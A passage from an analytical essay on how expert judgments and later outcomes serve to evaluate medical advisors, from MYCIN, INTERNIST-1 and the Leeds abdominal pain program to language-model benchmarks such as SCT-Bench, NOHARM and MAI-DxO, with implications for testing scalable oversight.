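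Letsinger then used the evaluators' marks to score the evaluators themselves. In 71 of 80 instances, an evaluator's own recommendation matched one of the ten prescriptions, so it could be given the marks that the other seven evaluators had given that prescription. The evaluators averaged 69.9%, well above the prescribers, and half of them outscored MYCIN, the highest-ranking prescriber. But they could have looked through the ten prescriptions before settling on a treatment, which may have reminded them of options they had overlooked. The scores also left out the nine recommendations that matched no prescription, and these unusual choices would probably have scored worse.

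According to the chapter, much of the disagreement concerned treatments that none of the evaluators had recommended. This suggests that the specialists agreed fairly well about what they would do themselves and less well about which other treatments they would accept from a colleague. Somebody who oversees an advisor mostly has to make the second kind of judgment, deciding whether a recommendation is acceptable even if it differs from their own.

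### What eight opinions are worth together

A panel can be more reliable than its members. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If r is the correlation between two judges and k is the number of judges, the reliability of their average is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When marks are either favorable or unfavorable, kappa is very close to the correlation between two judges, so we can use it as r. With eight judges and a kappa of 0.18, R = 1.44 / 2.26, or about 0.63. (The chapter's figure of 0.585 would lead to about 0.60.) This is the correlation we would expect between the two panels' scores if the Stanford group had recruited a second panel of eight similar specialists to mark the same 100 prescriptions. That correlation is respectable, given that pairs of judges agreed barely more than chance would predict. But each additional judge improves reliability by less. A reliability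 of 0.8 would have required about 19 judges, and 0.9 more than 40. Panels of that size were hardly practical, given how slowly ten evaluators had returned their forms in the second study.

The totals for each prescriber were a little more reliable than the verdicts on single prescriptions, because each total combined ten cases. Yu and colleagues reported an F value of 3.29, which implies a reliability of 1 − 1/3.29, or about 0.70. If the evaluators varied as much over the other nine prescribers as they did over all ten, leaving out the low-scoring medical student would reduce F to about 1.6 and the reliability to below 0.4. Another panel would very probably have put the student last again, but it might well have reordered the others, including MYCIN.

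Reliability in this sense means agreement with another panel of the same kind. The formula treats the judges as interchangeable and their errors as independent, so a panel whose members all share a mistake can still be rated perfectly reliable.

### Estimating the judges and the truth together

The Spearman-Brown formula also gives every judge equal weight, although some are better than others. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates and the likely truth about each item together, without an answer key.

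The method can start by treating the majority verdict on each item as provisionally true and counting how often each judge departs from it. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges with fewer errors, and uses these probabilities to re-estimate each judge's error rate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize. The full model allows for strict and lenient judges by giving each judge one error rate for good items and another for bad ones.

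Suppose that three judges mark the same many prescriptions as good or bad. For simplicity, assume that half the prescriptions are good and that each judge is wrong about good and bad ones equally often. Judges A and B agree on 74% of the prescriptions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If the judges err independently and do better than chance, only one set of accuracies fits these figures: A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. For example, A and B would both be right about 72% of the prescriptions and both wrong about 2%, so they would agree on 74%. Comparing each judge with the majority verdict would give initial accuracy estimates of 89%, 85% and 77%, and the repeated steps would then bring these to the correct values.

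The accuracy estimates can change the verdict on an item. Suppose B and C accept a prescription that A rejects. A simple vote favors it by two to one, but this pattern of marks is almost as likely if the prescription is bad (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054) as if it is good (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056).

All this depends on the judges making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that A and B learned the same mistaken rule. Each of them is right only 70% of the time, but they agree with each other on 90% of the prescriptions because they mostly go wrong on the same ones. C never learned the rule, is right 90% of the time and agrees with each of the others on 66%. The method has only the marks to work with, and gets the judges the wrong way around:

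| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors: true accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Independent errors: estimated accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| A and B share errors: true accuracy | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| A and B share errors: estimated accuracy | 95% | 95% | 68% |

If A and B now accept a prescription and C rejects it, the method gives odds of about 150 to 1 that the prescription is good, but more than three-quarters of such prescriptions would be bad.

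The analyst could not detect the error from the marks, because the wrong accuracy estimates reproduce them exactly. Judges trained elsewhere would help, because their marks might show that A and B agree more often than their accuracy can explain. But if everyone available learned the same rule, the only sign of trouble is that C looks like a poor judge, and C could just as well be a program that is more accurate than the panel.

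### Disagreement that an average hides

Averaging the judgments of a large enough panel mostly cancels errors that point in different directions. One evaluator may overlook a fever, another may misread a laboratory value, and a third may dislike a particular drug. Statisticians treat all of these errors as noise, even when the judge would give the same answer again the next day.

Averaging helps much less when judges hold different theories or want different things. When MYCIN's evaluators split four to four over chloramphenicol, a score of 50% for penicillin alone meant that half the panel thought the treatment was right and half thought it was wrong, not that it was mediocre. Another hundred evaluators would have measured the split more precisely without helping anyone decide which side to believe.

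Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found a split of this kind among psychiatrists. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 language model replies to invented messages about mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which of four models had written it. Before they began, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

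The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the eight scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40. For all the scales together, it was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, so by this measure averaging worked as well as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

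The average concealed a disagreement about standards on the boundaries scale, which rated how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterward, C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average of a 4 and a 2 is a 3, which matches neither standard. Adjusting for strictness, as Letsinger considered doing, would not help much either. C's marks hardly vary, so after adjustment they contain almost no information about which replies are better.

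Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical philosophies. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and Expert C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The researchers doubt that more discussion would have resolved it. The psychiatrists had already held a calibration session, and a longer one might have led them to conform instead of judging independently. One psychiatrist also pointed out that there is no blood test for a good reply. If that is right, there may be no correct answer for discussion to uncover.

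This argument is persuasive about values, but it may be too pessimistic about the boundaries scale. A and C would presumably have agreed on whether a reply told the user that it came from an AI, but they disagreed about whether it had to. If they had been asked only the factual question, their ratings would probably have been consistent, and the people running the evaluation could have decided openly how much the reminder should count.

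Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that such a split exists but not how common it is. Each rated each reply only once, so we cannot tell whether they would give the same ratings again, and people who explain their ratings afterward may make them sound more principled than they were. Jafari and colleagues also present Expert C's high marks on the two harm scales as part of a coherent view that the replies were both harmful and inadequate. That reading requires a high mark to mean more harm, but they describe 5 as the best mark on every scale. If 5 meant safe, C held a different view, that the replies were unusually safe but still inadequate.

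The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. Their ratings of these replies differed from the mean by about 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022). Averaged ratings are therefore least trustworthy for some of the replies that could do the most harm. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they begin, that developers keep the ratings separated by approach, and that strong disagreement lead to more cautious behavior by the system or review by a person.

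### Scoring against the spread of opinion

Medical schools have a test, the script concordance test, whose scoring preserves disagreement among experts. For each question, examinees read about a patient, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. They then rate how far the new information strengthens or weakens the case for that option, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experts answers the same questions. Under the usual scoring rule, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit and the others earn credit in proportion to their popularity. If seven members of a 13-person panel choose +1, four choose 0 and two choose +2, an examinee gets 1 point for +1, 4/7 for 0 and 2/7 for +2.

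SCT-Bench applies this test to language models. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the preprint that introduced it, describes 750 questions from ten collections. Between them, 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians had answered these questions. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the published version in NEJM AI (2025). The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several examinations but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

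A score of 67.8% does not mean that o3 got a third of the questions wrong. In the example with 13 panelists, a panelist picked at random would score only 76% on that question, on average. A program that only predicted the most popular answer would score 100%, even if it understood the patient no better than the panelists did.

The models lost marks because they chose the ends of the scale too often and often failed to recognize that a new fact should change nothing. The researchers called this overconfidence. But Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity*, had already shown that the format penalizes anyone who favors extreme answers. When they reanalyzed an earlier test, they found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing the ends of the scale, and that someone who chose the midpoint every time would have beaten most of those who used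 the scale as intended. They also objected that the scoring key contains logical inconsistencies, and that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored how much the key would change with a different panel. They concluded that this way of scoring could not be recommended. The models' tendency to choose extremes may still be a real fault, but the low scores are weak evidence of it.

The scoring rule also treats every kind of disagreement alike. If six panelists think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and five think it makes it less likely, an examinee can earn full or nearly full credit by taking either side, although at most one side is right. Partial credit for each view is reasonable if the panelists are weighing the same risks differently. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing the questions, infer that close agreement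 with the panel corresponds to the best use of the information, an assumption the test cannot check. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a study of a training course that used 13 geriatricians as its panel, is more careful and describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical tests for language models, list the public SCT-Bench questions among their "verifiable" tasks, next to licensing exam questions and dosage-style calculations, but a computer can verify only that an answer matches the panel's, not that the panel was right.

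### Asking narrower questions

Evaluators agree much more when they have less to decide. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians checked a model's answers against a list of specific criteria, making 1,296 judgments on 159 questions. Their mean kappa was 0.81, compared with about 0.18 for MYCIN's evaluators. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 study compared each physician's marks with a joint verdict of the other two, which is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. A fourth physician settled any differences between those two. But the gap is too large for this method to explain all of it.

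The narrow criteria still left room for opinion. The physicians' marks matched the joint verdict most closely on clinical calculations and less closely on recommendations and on how well an answer applied the evidence. The physicians also had no part in writing the criteria. Whoever wrote them had already decided what a good answer must contain, the kind of question that divided Experts A and C. A high kappa shows that different people can apply a standard in the same way, but another group might have written a different standard.

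Developers now also use agreement between experts as a pass mark for AI judges. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, uses a language model to grade written plans. To qualify, the model had to agree with the majority of four human planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another on average. It also had to meet a separate standard for spotting failures. On 190 verdicts, the planners' mean kappa with one another was 0.43, and the model's kappa with the majority was 0.54.

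The majority verdict of four planners is less noisy than any one planner's, so the model could agree with it more closely than the planners agreed with each other without being a better judge. The reasoning behind the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a fifth planner no better than the others should agree with the combined verdict of the four at about 0.57. The model that MA-Bench adopted was therefore roughly as good as one more planner, and a model that only just reached 0.43 would have been noticeably worse.

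## How far did the verdict depend on the cases chosen?

Judges can score only the cases they are given, even if they always agree. The 1982 evaluation of INTERNIST-1 gives some idea of how much the choice of cases matters. Its cases came with answers, so it needed no expert panel, and Miller and colleagues reported which cases they left out and why.

### What the INTERNIST-1 test left out

The test used clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these teaching cases, a doctor (the discussant) reasons aloud about a patient before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The Pittsburgh group had already run hundreds of cases through INTERNIST-1 to find and fix its faults, many of them CPCs from the same journal. For the test, the group chose cases from 1969 because it had never run any of the journal's cases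 from that year. Nobody changed the knowledge base during the test, and the program received only the findings available to the discussant.

Miller and colleagues counted major diagnoses, those central to the patient's illness, and one patient could have several. A diagnosis was correct if the pathologists confirmed it or if everyone agreed on it. The program got credit if it gave the right disease as a definite diagnosis or put it at the top of a list it could not narrow down. The same rules applied to the discussants and the hospital clinicians who had looked after the patients.

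| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct (of 43) | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Wrong and definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong and tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program got three fewer diagnoses right than the clinicians, too small a difference to mean much in a set of 43. It did clearly worse than the discussants. It reached fewer definite conclusions than either group of doctors, but those it reached were about as reliable as theirs. It was right in 17 of 22 (77%), compared with 23 of 31 for the clinicians (74%) and 29 of 40 for the discussants (73%).

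The program and the doctors often missed the same diagnoses. Of the 18 that the program missed, the clinicians, the discussant or both had also missed 11. Four of the five times the program reached a wrong definite conclusion, the discussant had also named a wrong disease. A doctor as skilled as the discussants, checking the program's conclusions against his own, might well have failed to catch those four errors.

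The program's most common error, made six times, was to attribute a finding to a disease that had not caused it. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder brought on by liver failure. Low potassium can contribute to that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. In another case it could not distinguish whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and concluded that a patient with pancreatitis had liver cancer.

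All these figures come from 19 cases. Miller and colleagues had reviewed 42, but dropped the other 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses. They argued that these cases would not be a fair test, since the program could not diagnose a disease for which it had no profile. That is reasonable if the aim is to test how well the program reasons about diseases it covers. But a doctor with an undiagnosed patient cannot apply the same filter, because the doctor would need to know the diagnosis to tell whether the program covers it.

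Miller and colleagues did not estimate how much the filter raised the program's score, but we can do so roughly. They estimated that the program covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If, on unselected cases, it had still found 58% of the diagnoses it covered and none of the others, it would have found about 42% of all major diagnoses (0.58 × 0.725). The doctors' scores would probably have changed little, since Miller and colleagues say that the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the ones they kept. If the doctors' scores had stayed the same, the program would have trailed the hospital clinicians by about 23 percentage points instead of 7.

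The 42% is more likely to be too high than too low. Dropping a case if any of its diagnoses is missing removes mostly patients with several diseases. At 72.5% coverage, a patient with one major diagnosis has a 72.5% chance of staying in the test, and a patient with four has a 28% chance. The program was weakest on these patients with several diseases because it dealt with one problem at a time and could not withdraw a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it. A disease without a profile would also have produced findings that the program might have attributed to another disease, adding wrong diagnoses to the missing ones.

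Project members had to read the final diagnoses to pick the cases. Someone then had to translate each published case into the program's vocabulary of about 3,550 findings. This takes some judgment, and whoever did it may have known the diagnosis at the time, which is another reason for caution.

Miller and colleagues cautioned against using CPCs to validate a program for clinical use. They wrote that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for that purpose, and that a trial on new patients would have to measure its accuracy, cost and danger to those patients.

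### The same programs on other patients

A Canadian study published in 1999 tested Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on hospital patients. Physicians in Calgary reviewed the records of 1,144 consecutive admissions to a medical teaching unit. They kept the 154 patients who had come in with a recent, undiagnosed illness and whose final diagnosis was objectively proven. Without knowing the final diagnoses, two other physicians separately entered the findings available at referral into QMR. Both knew the program but were not experts in it.

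The right disease was among QMR's top five suggestions for 62 patients (40%) when one physician used the program, and for 56 (36%) when the other did. It came first for 23% of patients. It appeared somewhere on the list for 65%, but some lists ran to more than 150 diseases, and investigating all of them would not be good for the patient.

In an earlier test, QMR listed the right disease in its top five for 93% of 27 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The testers entered all the final information about each case, including the results of investigations. The Calgary physicians entered only what a consultant would have had at the start, when a doctor would most want help. The two studies differed in other ways, but the timing of the information probably explains much of the gap between 93% and 40%.

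Missing diseases explain little of it. QMR had no profile for the diagnosis of 17 of the 154 patients, and leaving them out raises the two scores only to 45% and 41%. The same filter may have added 16 points to INTERNIST-1's score but would have added only about five here. The effect is smaller because ordinary patients mostly have common diseases. Twelve of the 154 had blood clots in the lungs, for example. QMR covered only 78% of the different diseases in the study, but those accounted for 89% of the patients. The effect of the same gap in a program's knowledge can therefore vary greatly with the cases chosen.

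The Leeds program had a different problem. Its frequencies came from patients in Leeds, where it diagnosed about 92% of patients correctly in its first trial. When surgeons in Copenhagen tried it on their own patients in the mid-1970s, it was right only about two-thirds of the time.

Bayes' theorem suggests how this can happen. In the earlier example, one disease was three times as common as another, but a certain finding shifted the odds to 4 to 3 in favor of the rarer one. In a town where the common disease is six times as common as the rarer one, the same finding leaves the odds at 3 to 2 in favor of the common disease, but the program still prints 4 to 3 for the rarer one.

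Suppose instead that the diseases are equally common in both towns, but doctors in the second town press harder on the abdomen, or use a word such as "tenderness" more freely, and so record the finding in 40% of patients with the common disease instead of 20%. The correct odds shift by as much as before. The program again does not account for the shift, and the surgeon could not tell this from its output. Correcting the problem requires collecting frequencies from local patients and agreeing on what each term means, both of which take time.

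Critics had raised the same worry about MYCIN, pointing out that bacterial resistance differs between regions. A good score in the hospital where a program was developed is evidence of how well it works there, and at least one test elsewhere is needed to find out whether it works as well in other hospitals.

### Hard cases or consecutive patients

MYCIN's builders defended the use of hard, varied cases in the meningitis study with a good argument. Evaluators had to rate ten prescriptions for each case, which was a lot of work. A routine infection takes as much work to judge as any other, but the student and the professor may well prescribe the same drug for it, and then the case doesn't help tell them apart. Ten consecutive patients might also have included no tuberculosis or fungal infection, the conditions in which poor advice does the most damage. And doctors tend to call in a consultant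 when a case is difficult, so difficult cases resemble the ones they would have used MYCIN for.

The argument for testing on consecutive patients is that they arrive in the proportions the program will meet in use, and nobody can pick them to suit the program. A score on hand-picked cases partly reflects the selection. The mix of cases can even change which of two advisors scores higher. Suppose advisor A is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones, while advisor B is right on 90% and 70%. If nine patients in ten are routine, A scores 91.5% and B scores 88%. If nine in ten are hard, A scores 63.5% and B scores 72%. Both results are correct, so a hospital should choose between A and B according to the patients it expects to ask about.

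When doctors pick hard cases, they pick ones that are hard for doctors, but the Calgary study suggests that quite different cases can be hard for a program. QMR put thoracic actinomycosis, a rare infection, at the top of its list for a 75-year-old man with a mass on his chest wall. For a man with diabetes, fever, night sweats and increasing drowsiness, it listed 85 possible diseases but left out the correct one, a staphylococcal infection of the blood and a joint. The Calgary physicians remark that a clinician would have recognized the signs of infection immediately. A panel looking for challenging cases would probably have chosen the first case and passed over the second.

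The MYCIN group's argument for hard cases justifies its own study better than it supports a general rule. The group wanted to rank prescribers on a small budget, and hard cases are efficient for that. They are less suitable for estimating how often the advice will be wrong in practice, and they may miss the program's weak spots.

An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both by starting from consecutive patients, sorting them into types, testing a larger share of the rare and dangerous types, and then weighting each type's results by how common it is. This requires a record of all the patients, including those left out of the test, because without one the evaluator can't calculate the score on everyone from the score on the chosen cases. The Calgary study had such a record for its 1,144 admissions.

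### What ten clean cases say about rare harm

MYCIN missed no treatable pathogen in its ten cases. That sounds reassuring, but ten cases can reveal only frequent errors. If an advisor makes a certain error in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An advisor that missed the pathogen in 26% of all patients would still get through ten cases without a miss about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, MYCIN's record of no misses is therefore compatible with any true miss rate up to 26%. The best-rated professor's single miss is compatible with rates from under 1% to about 45%, so we cannot tell from the study which of the two was safer.

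Under the rule of three, a shortcut for larger numbers of cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without a failure. Showing that an error occurs in fewer than 1% of cases therefore takes about 300 cases without a failure, or about 475 if there is one failure. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Comparisons take even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one advisor harms 1% of patients and another 2%, a study needs about 2,300 cases for each.

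With 300 cases, the MYCIN design would have required each of the eight evaluators to rate 3,000 prescriptions, which is more work than a panel can do.

The arithmetic also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases where people will use the advice. A physician selected MYCIN's ten test cases, so even the 26% applies only to cases chosen in the same way. Success on thousands of cases in Leeds would not have shown how often the Leeds program would mislead a surgeon in Copenhagen.

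*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) directly tested language models for harmful recommendations. It used 100 real cases, spread over ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases for how much they would help or harm the patient, with three ratings for each action. The researchers compared the recommendations of 31 models with these ratings and found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

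About 77% of the errors were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. A reader who checks only whether each item of advice is sensible can easily overlook omissions. The missed tuberculosis in the MYCIN study was the same sort of error.

Scores on existing tests of medical knowledge and general ability predicted safety only moderately (a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64), accounting for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. A developer who chose the model with the best exam results would often miss the safest one. The best models scored about 10 percentage points higher on safety than generalist physicians, so relying on a doctor alone also carries risk.

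One hundred cases were enough to show that severe errors were common in some models, but would be too few to show that a good model was safe. A model with no severe errors in 100 cases could still make them in up to 3% of similar cases, which would be a very large number of patients for a system that advises millions of people. The ratings were also experts' predictions of harm. No patient received the advice, so an action that the experts wrongly thought safe would have counted as safe.

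### Microsoft's AI and the doctors it beat

AI now easily outperforms generalist doctors on CPCs, the kind of case on which INTERNIST-1 fell short. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases from 2017 to 2025 into simulated consultations. They used these to test Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the possible diagnoses, for instance, another argues against the leading diagnosis and a third objects to expensive tests. *Science* published the later results in October 2026.

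Each simulation starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case file, called the Gatekeeper, supplies only what the user asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. In early trials it had answered that the result was not available, but users could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

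In one important respect, MAI-DxO faced a better test of diagnosis than INTERNIST-1 did in 1982. It had to choose what to ask, whereas INTERNIST-1 was given the findings that a doctor had already thought worth collecting.

MAI-DxO identified the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% without reference works and 36% with textbooks and online sources. The AI was therefore nearly four times as accurate as physicians without references, but only a little over twice as accurate as those with them. The 2025 preprint had reported a fourfold difference, with 80% for the AI and 20% for physicians. The comparison with physicians who could use references is more useful, because doctors do look things up when a patient's illness baffles them.

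The physicians in the preprint were capable doctors who practiced in the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL, describes those in the *Science* study as general physicians, and EconoTimes notes that each worked alone, with no specialist teams in the comparison. A generalist in a hospital would normally refer such a patient to a specialist or ask colleagues.

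The 1982 study gives a rough idea of what that leaves out. On cases from the same journal, the clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital found 65% of the major diagnoses and the discussants found 81%. Their task was much easier in some ways, because the clinicians could see the patient over time and the discussants received all the findings at once. The scoring was also different. Still, the figures suggest that 36% is well below what the profession can achieve on such cases when the right people work on them. Microsoft AI announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), but the system beat generalists working alone, which is some way short of beating the specialists they would consult.

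The verdict depends on the cases as much as on the doctors. All 304 cases were published consecutively in a journal, which rules out selection by the researchers but not by the journal's editors, who print a case because it is instructive and has an answer. A few of the diagnoses are common, such as pneumonia from Covid-19, and others are as obscure as low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumor. Patients whose symptoms pass without explanation don't get into the journal, so the results are weak evidence of whether the system would recognize that a patient needs no further tests.

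A second set of cases, drawn from a large database of emergency admissions, is closer to ordinary work. On these, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The AI's score was almost the same as on the journal's cases, but the physicians' was 11 points higher than their better result there, so the AI's lead shrank from 47 points to 33. The rarity of the journal's cases cannot account for this remaining lead, which is still large. In the earlier Boston study of 76 real emergency patients, an older model beat the better of two attending physicians by about 12 points when the patients had just arrived and their records held the least information. The systems, doctors and tasks all differed between the studies, so we can't attribute the smaller gap to the patients alone.

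Choosing cases from 1969 kept INTERNIST-1 from being tested on cases it had been developed with. Choosing a past year does not protect a test of a language model in the same way, because old CPCs and their answers may be in the model's training data even if the developers carefully avoid using them. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases while they developed their system. They chose recent cases partly because many had been published after the models' training data ended.

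The simulation may also have leaked answers, since the Gatekeeper had the final diagnosis in its file. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave the diagnosis away. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of responses could still do so, which is too few to explain a lead of this size.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. According to KSL, the study will test how well the system can sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Many of those patients will presumably have conditions too ordinary for a medical journal to publish.

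### Choosing tasks to test oversight

An experiment on scalable oversight usually needs tasks with known answers, so that researchers can check whether the overseers reached the right verdict. Selecting tasks this way, like the case selection in the INTERNIST-1 study, depends on the answer, so an overseer in real use cannot do it. It also tends to remove the tasks on which people most need help, such as those where experts disagree or where the outcome takes years to appear.

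Researchers can at least report how many cases they excluded. Suppose that overseers catch 80% of an AI's bad advice on tasks with an answer key, but only 60% of the tasks people want the AI to do have one. If bad advice is equally common in tasks with and without a key, overseers catch between 48% and 88% of all the bad advice, depending on how much they catch in the tasks that nobody could score. Miller and colleagues made this kind of calculation possible by reporting that they had kept 19 of 42 cases.

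The difficulty of the tasks matters too. An overseer has to catch the AI's errors, and some may occur on tasks that look easy, as QMR's did with the feverish diabetic. People are likely to check such tasks least carefully. Researchers often pick tasks that people find hard, reasonably assuming that a more capable AI would outperform them there, but finding errors where nobody thought to look requires a sample of ordinary tasks, including dull ones.

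People in an experiment should have the help they would have at work. If Microsoft had tested only physicians without reference works, the gap between the physicians and the machine would have looked 14 points wider. A weak baseline like this can make a new oversight method look better than it is, because people who use the method may beat people with no help but do no better than people with a search engine and an hour to use it.

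Rare, severe errors need a separate test. Showing that an advisor gives disastrous advice no more than once in 10,000 consultations would take about 30,000 cases with no disastrous advice, and people who know less than the advisor could not reliably confirm that there was none. Testers could use fewer cases by concentrating on situations where a mistake would be disastrous, but someone would have to list those situations in advance. The list will come from people who know how human advisors fail, and a superhuman advisor may fail in other ways.

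## Could something other than expert opinion serve as the truth?

People can learn from later events that an advisor was wrong, even if they know less than the advisor. For example, a patient with no surgical training can learn that the appendix a surgeon removed was healthy. MYCIN's builders considered testing their program against later events but decided to rely on experts. Researchers working on abdominal pain and heart tracings did use later events, so they could ask whether their programs were better than the doctors.

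### Two definitions of a correct answer

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes two possible reference standards for an expert system. An outcome standard is whatever eventually turns out to be correct. An expert standard is what a human specialist says is correct, given the same information as the program.

Researchers often use outcome standards to test new diagnostic methods. To learn whether a blood test detects liver disease, they can give it to patients who are also having a liver biopsy and compare the results. If the blood test predicts the biopsy results well enough, future patients may not need a biopsy.

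MYCIN's builders rejected outcomes as the standard because an unexpected organism or an unlucky death can make sound advice look wrong. Their objection assumes that it is fair to judge a decision only by what the doctor could have known at the time. An expert who reads the same case summary as the program can at least try to judge it that way.

The argument is convincing for a single patient but weaker for a large group. Suppose an unforeseeable organism turns up in 5% of cases. Every prescriber then loses about five percentage points, and their ranking stays roughly the same. Over several hundred patients, the prescribers who best judge which organisms are likely will also tend to cover the actual organism most often. An outcome standard also makes such large tests easier, because no specialist has to rate each prescription.

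But outcomes can't be used to judge all of the advice. A laboratory test can show which organism a patient had, but not whether a second drug was worth its side effects. The missed-pathogen column in MYCIN's results therefore made doctors who prescribed more drugs than their patients needed look better than they were. MYCIN's builders wanted the whole treatment judged, which only a person could do.

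Grading MYCIN against expert opinion meant that it got credit for any mistake it shared with the experts. A program that copied the experts, including their errors, would have received the highest score, so this standard could not have shown that MYCIN was more accurate than they were.

### What the surgeons found in Leeds

Hasman points out in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the Leeds group had a reference standard because of the condition it chose to study. A handful of diseases cause nearly all acute abdominal pain. Doctors usually diagnose it from symptoms and physical signs, and the surgeon often sees the cause within hours.

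For 11 months of 1971, the group tried to include every emergency patient admitted to one surgical unit with abdominal pain that had begun within the past week. After a few exclusions, including a patient whose diagnosis remained in doubt even after an operation, there were 304. For each patient, the group entered into the program what the registrar (a mid-ranking surgeon) found on first examination. The surgeons did not see the program's answer, which might have influenced how they managed the patient.

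| Who made the diagnosis | Patients | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 304 | 91.8% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 304 | 79.6% |
| Registrars | 304 | 77.0% |
| House surgeons (junior doctors) | 266 | 72.2% |

The program beat the doctors even though the comparison favored the doctors in two ways. The senior clinicians often saw the patient hours after the registrar had, when the signs had become clearer. The program's 25 failures also included ten patients it had no chance of diagnosing correctly. Eight had conditions outside its list, and for the other two the doctors could not agree on which findings to enter. Without these ten, it would have scored 94.9%. The group preferred the lower figure that included them because a surgeon can't be sure that a new patient has one of the listed diseases. The INTERNIST-1 team instead dropped cases that its program did not cover.

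The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior clinicians recognized 75. It also made fewer false diagnoses of appendicitis in patients whose pain turned out to have no serious cause, with six compared to the senior clinicians' 27. The program therefore did not find more cases merely by diagnosing appendicitis more readily, which would have raised more false alarms.

Treating expert opinion as the truth would have hidden this result. The program was right about 37 more patients than the senior clinicians were, so it must have correctly diagnosed at least 37 patients whom they did not diagnose correctly. If the group had used the senior clinicians' opinions as the standard, the clinicians would have scored 100% by definition, and the program would have been marked wrong on all of these patients and scored at most 87.8%.

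The program outperformed doctors at least partly because it used records of earlier patients. Hasman describes a related experiment in which the group replaced the frequencies in those records with clinicians' own estimates, which were less accurate, and the program's performance fell significantly.

The reference standard would have been more reliable if surgeons had operated on every patient. The largest diagnostic group, with 149 patients, was "nonspecific abdominal pain," which mostly meant that nobody had found a cause. Surgeons operated on twenty-odd of these patients and found nothing wrong. For most of the others, the evidence for the diagnosis was that the pain went away. If a mild appendicitis had cleared up without surgery, the researchers would have recorded it as nonspecific pain.

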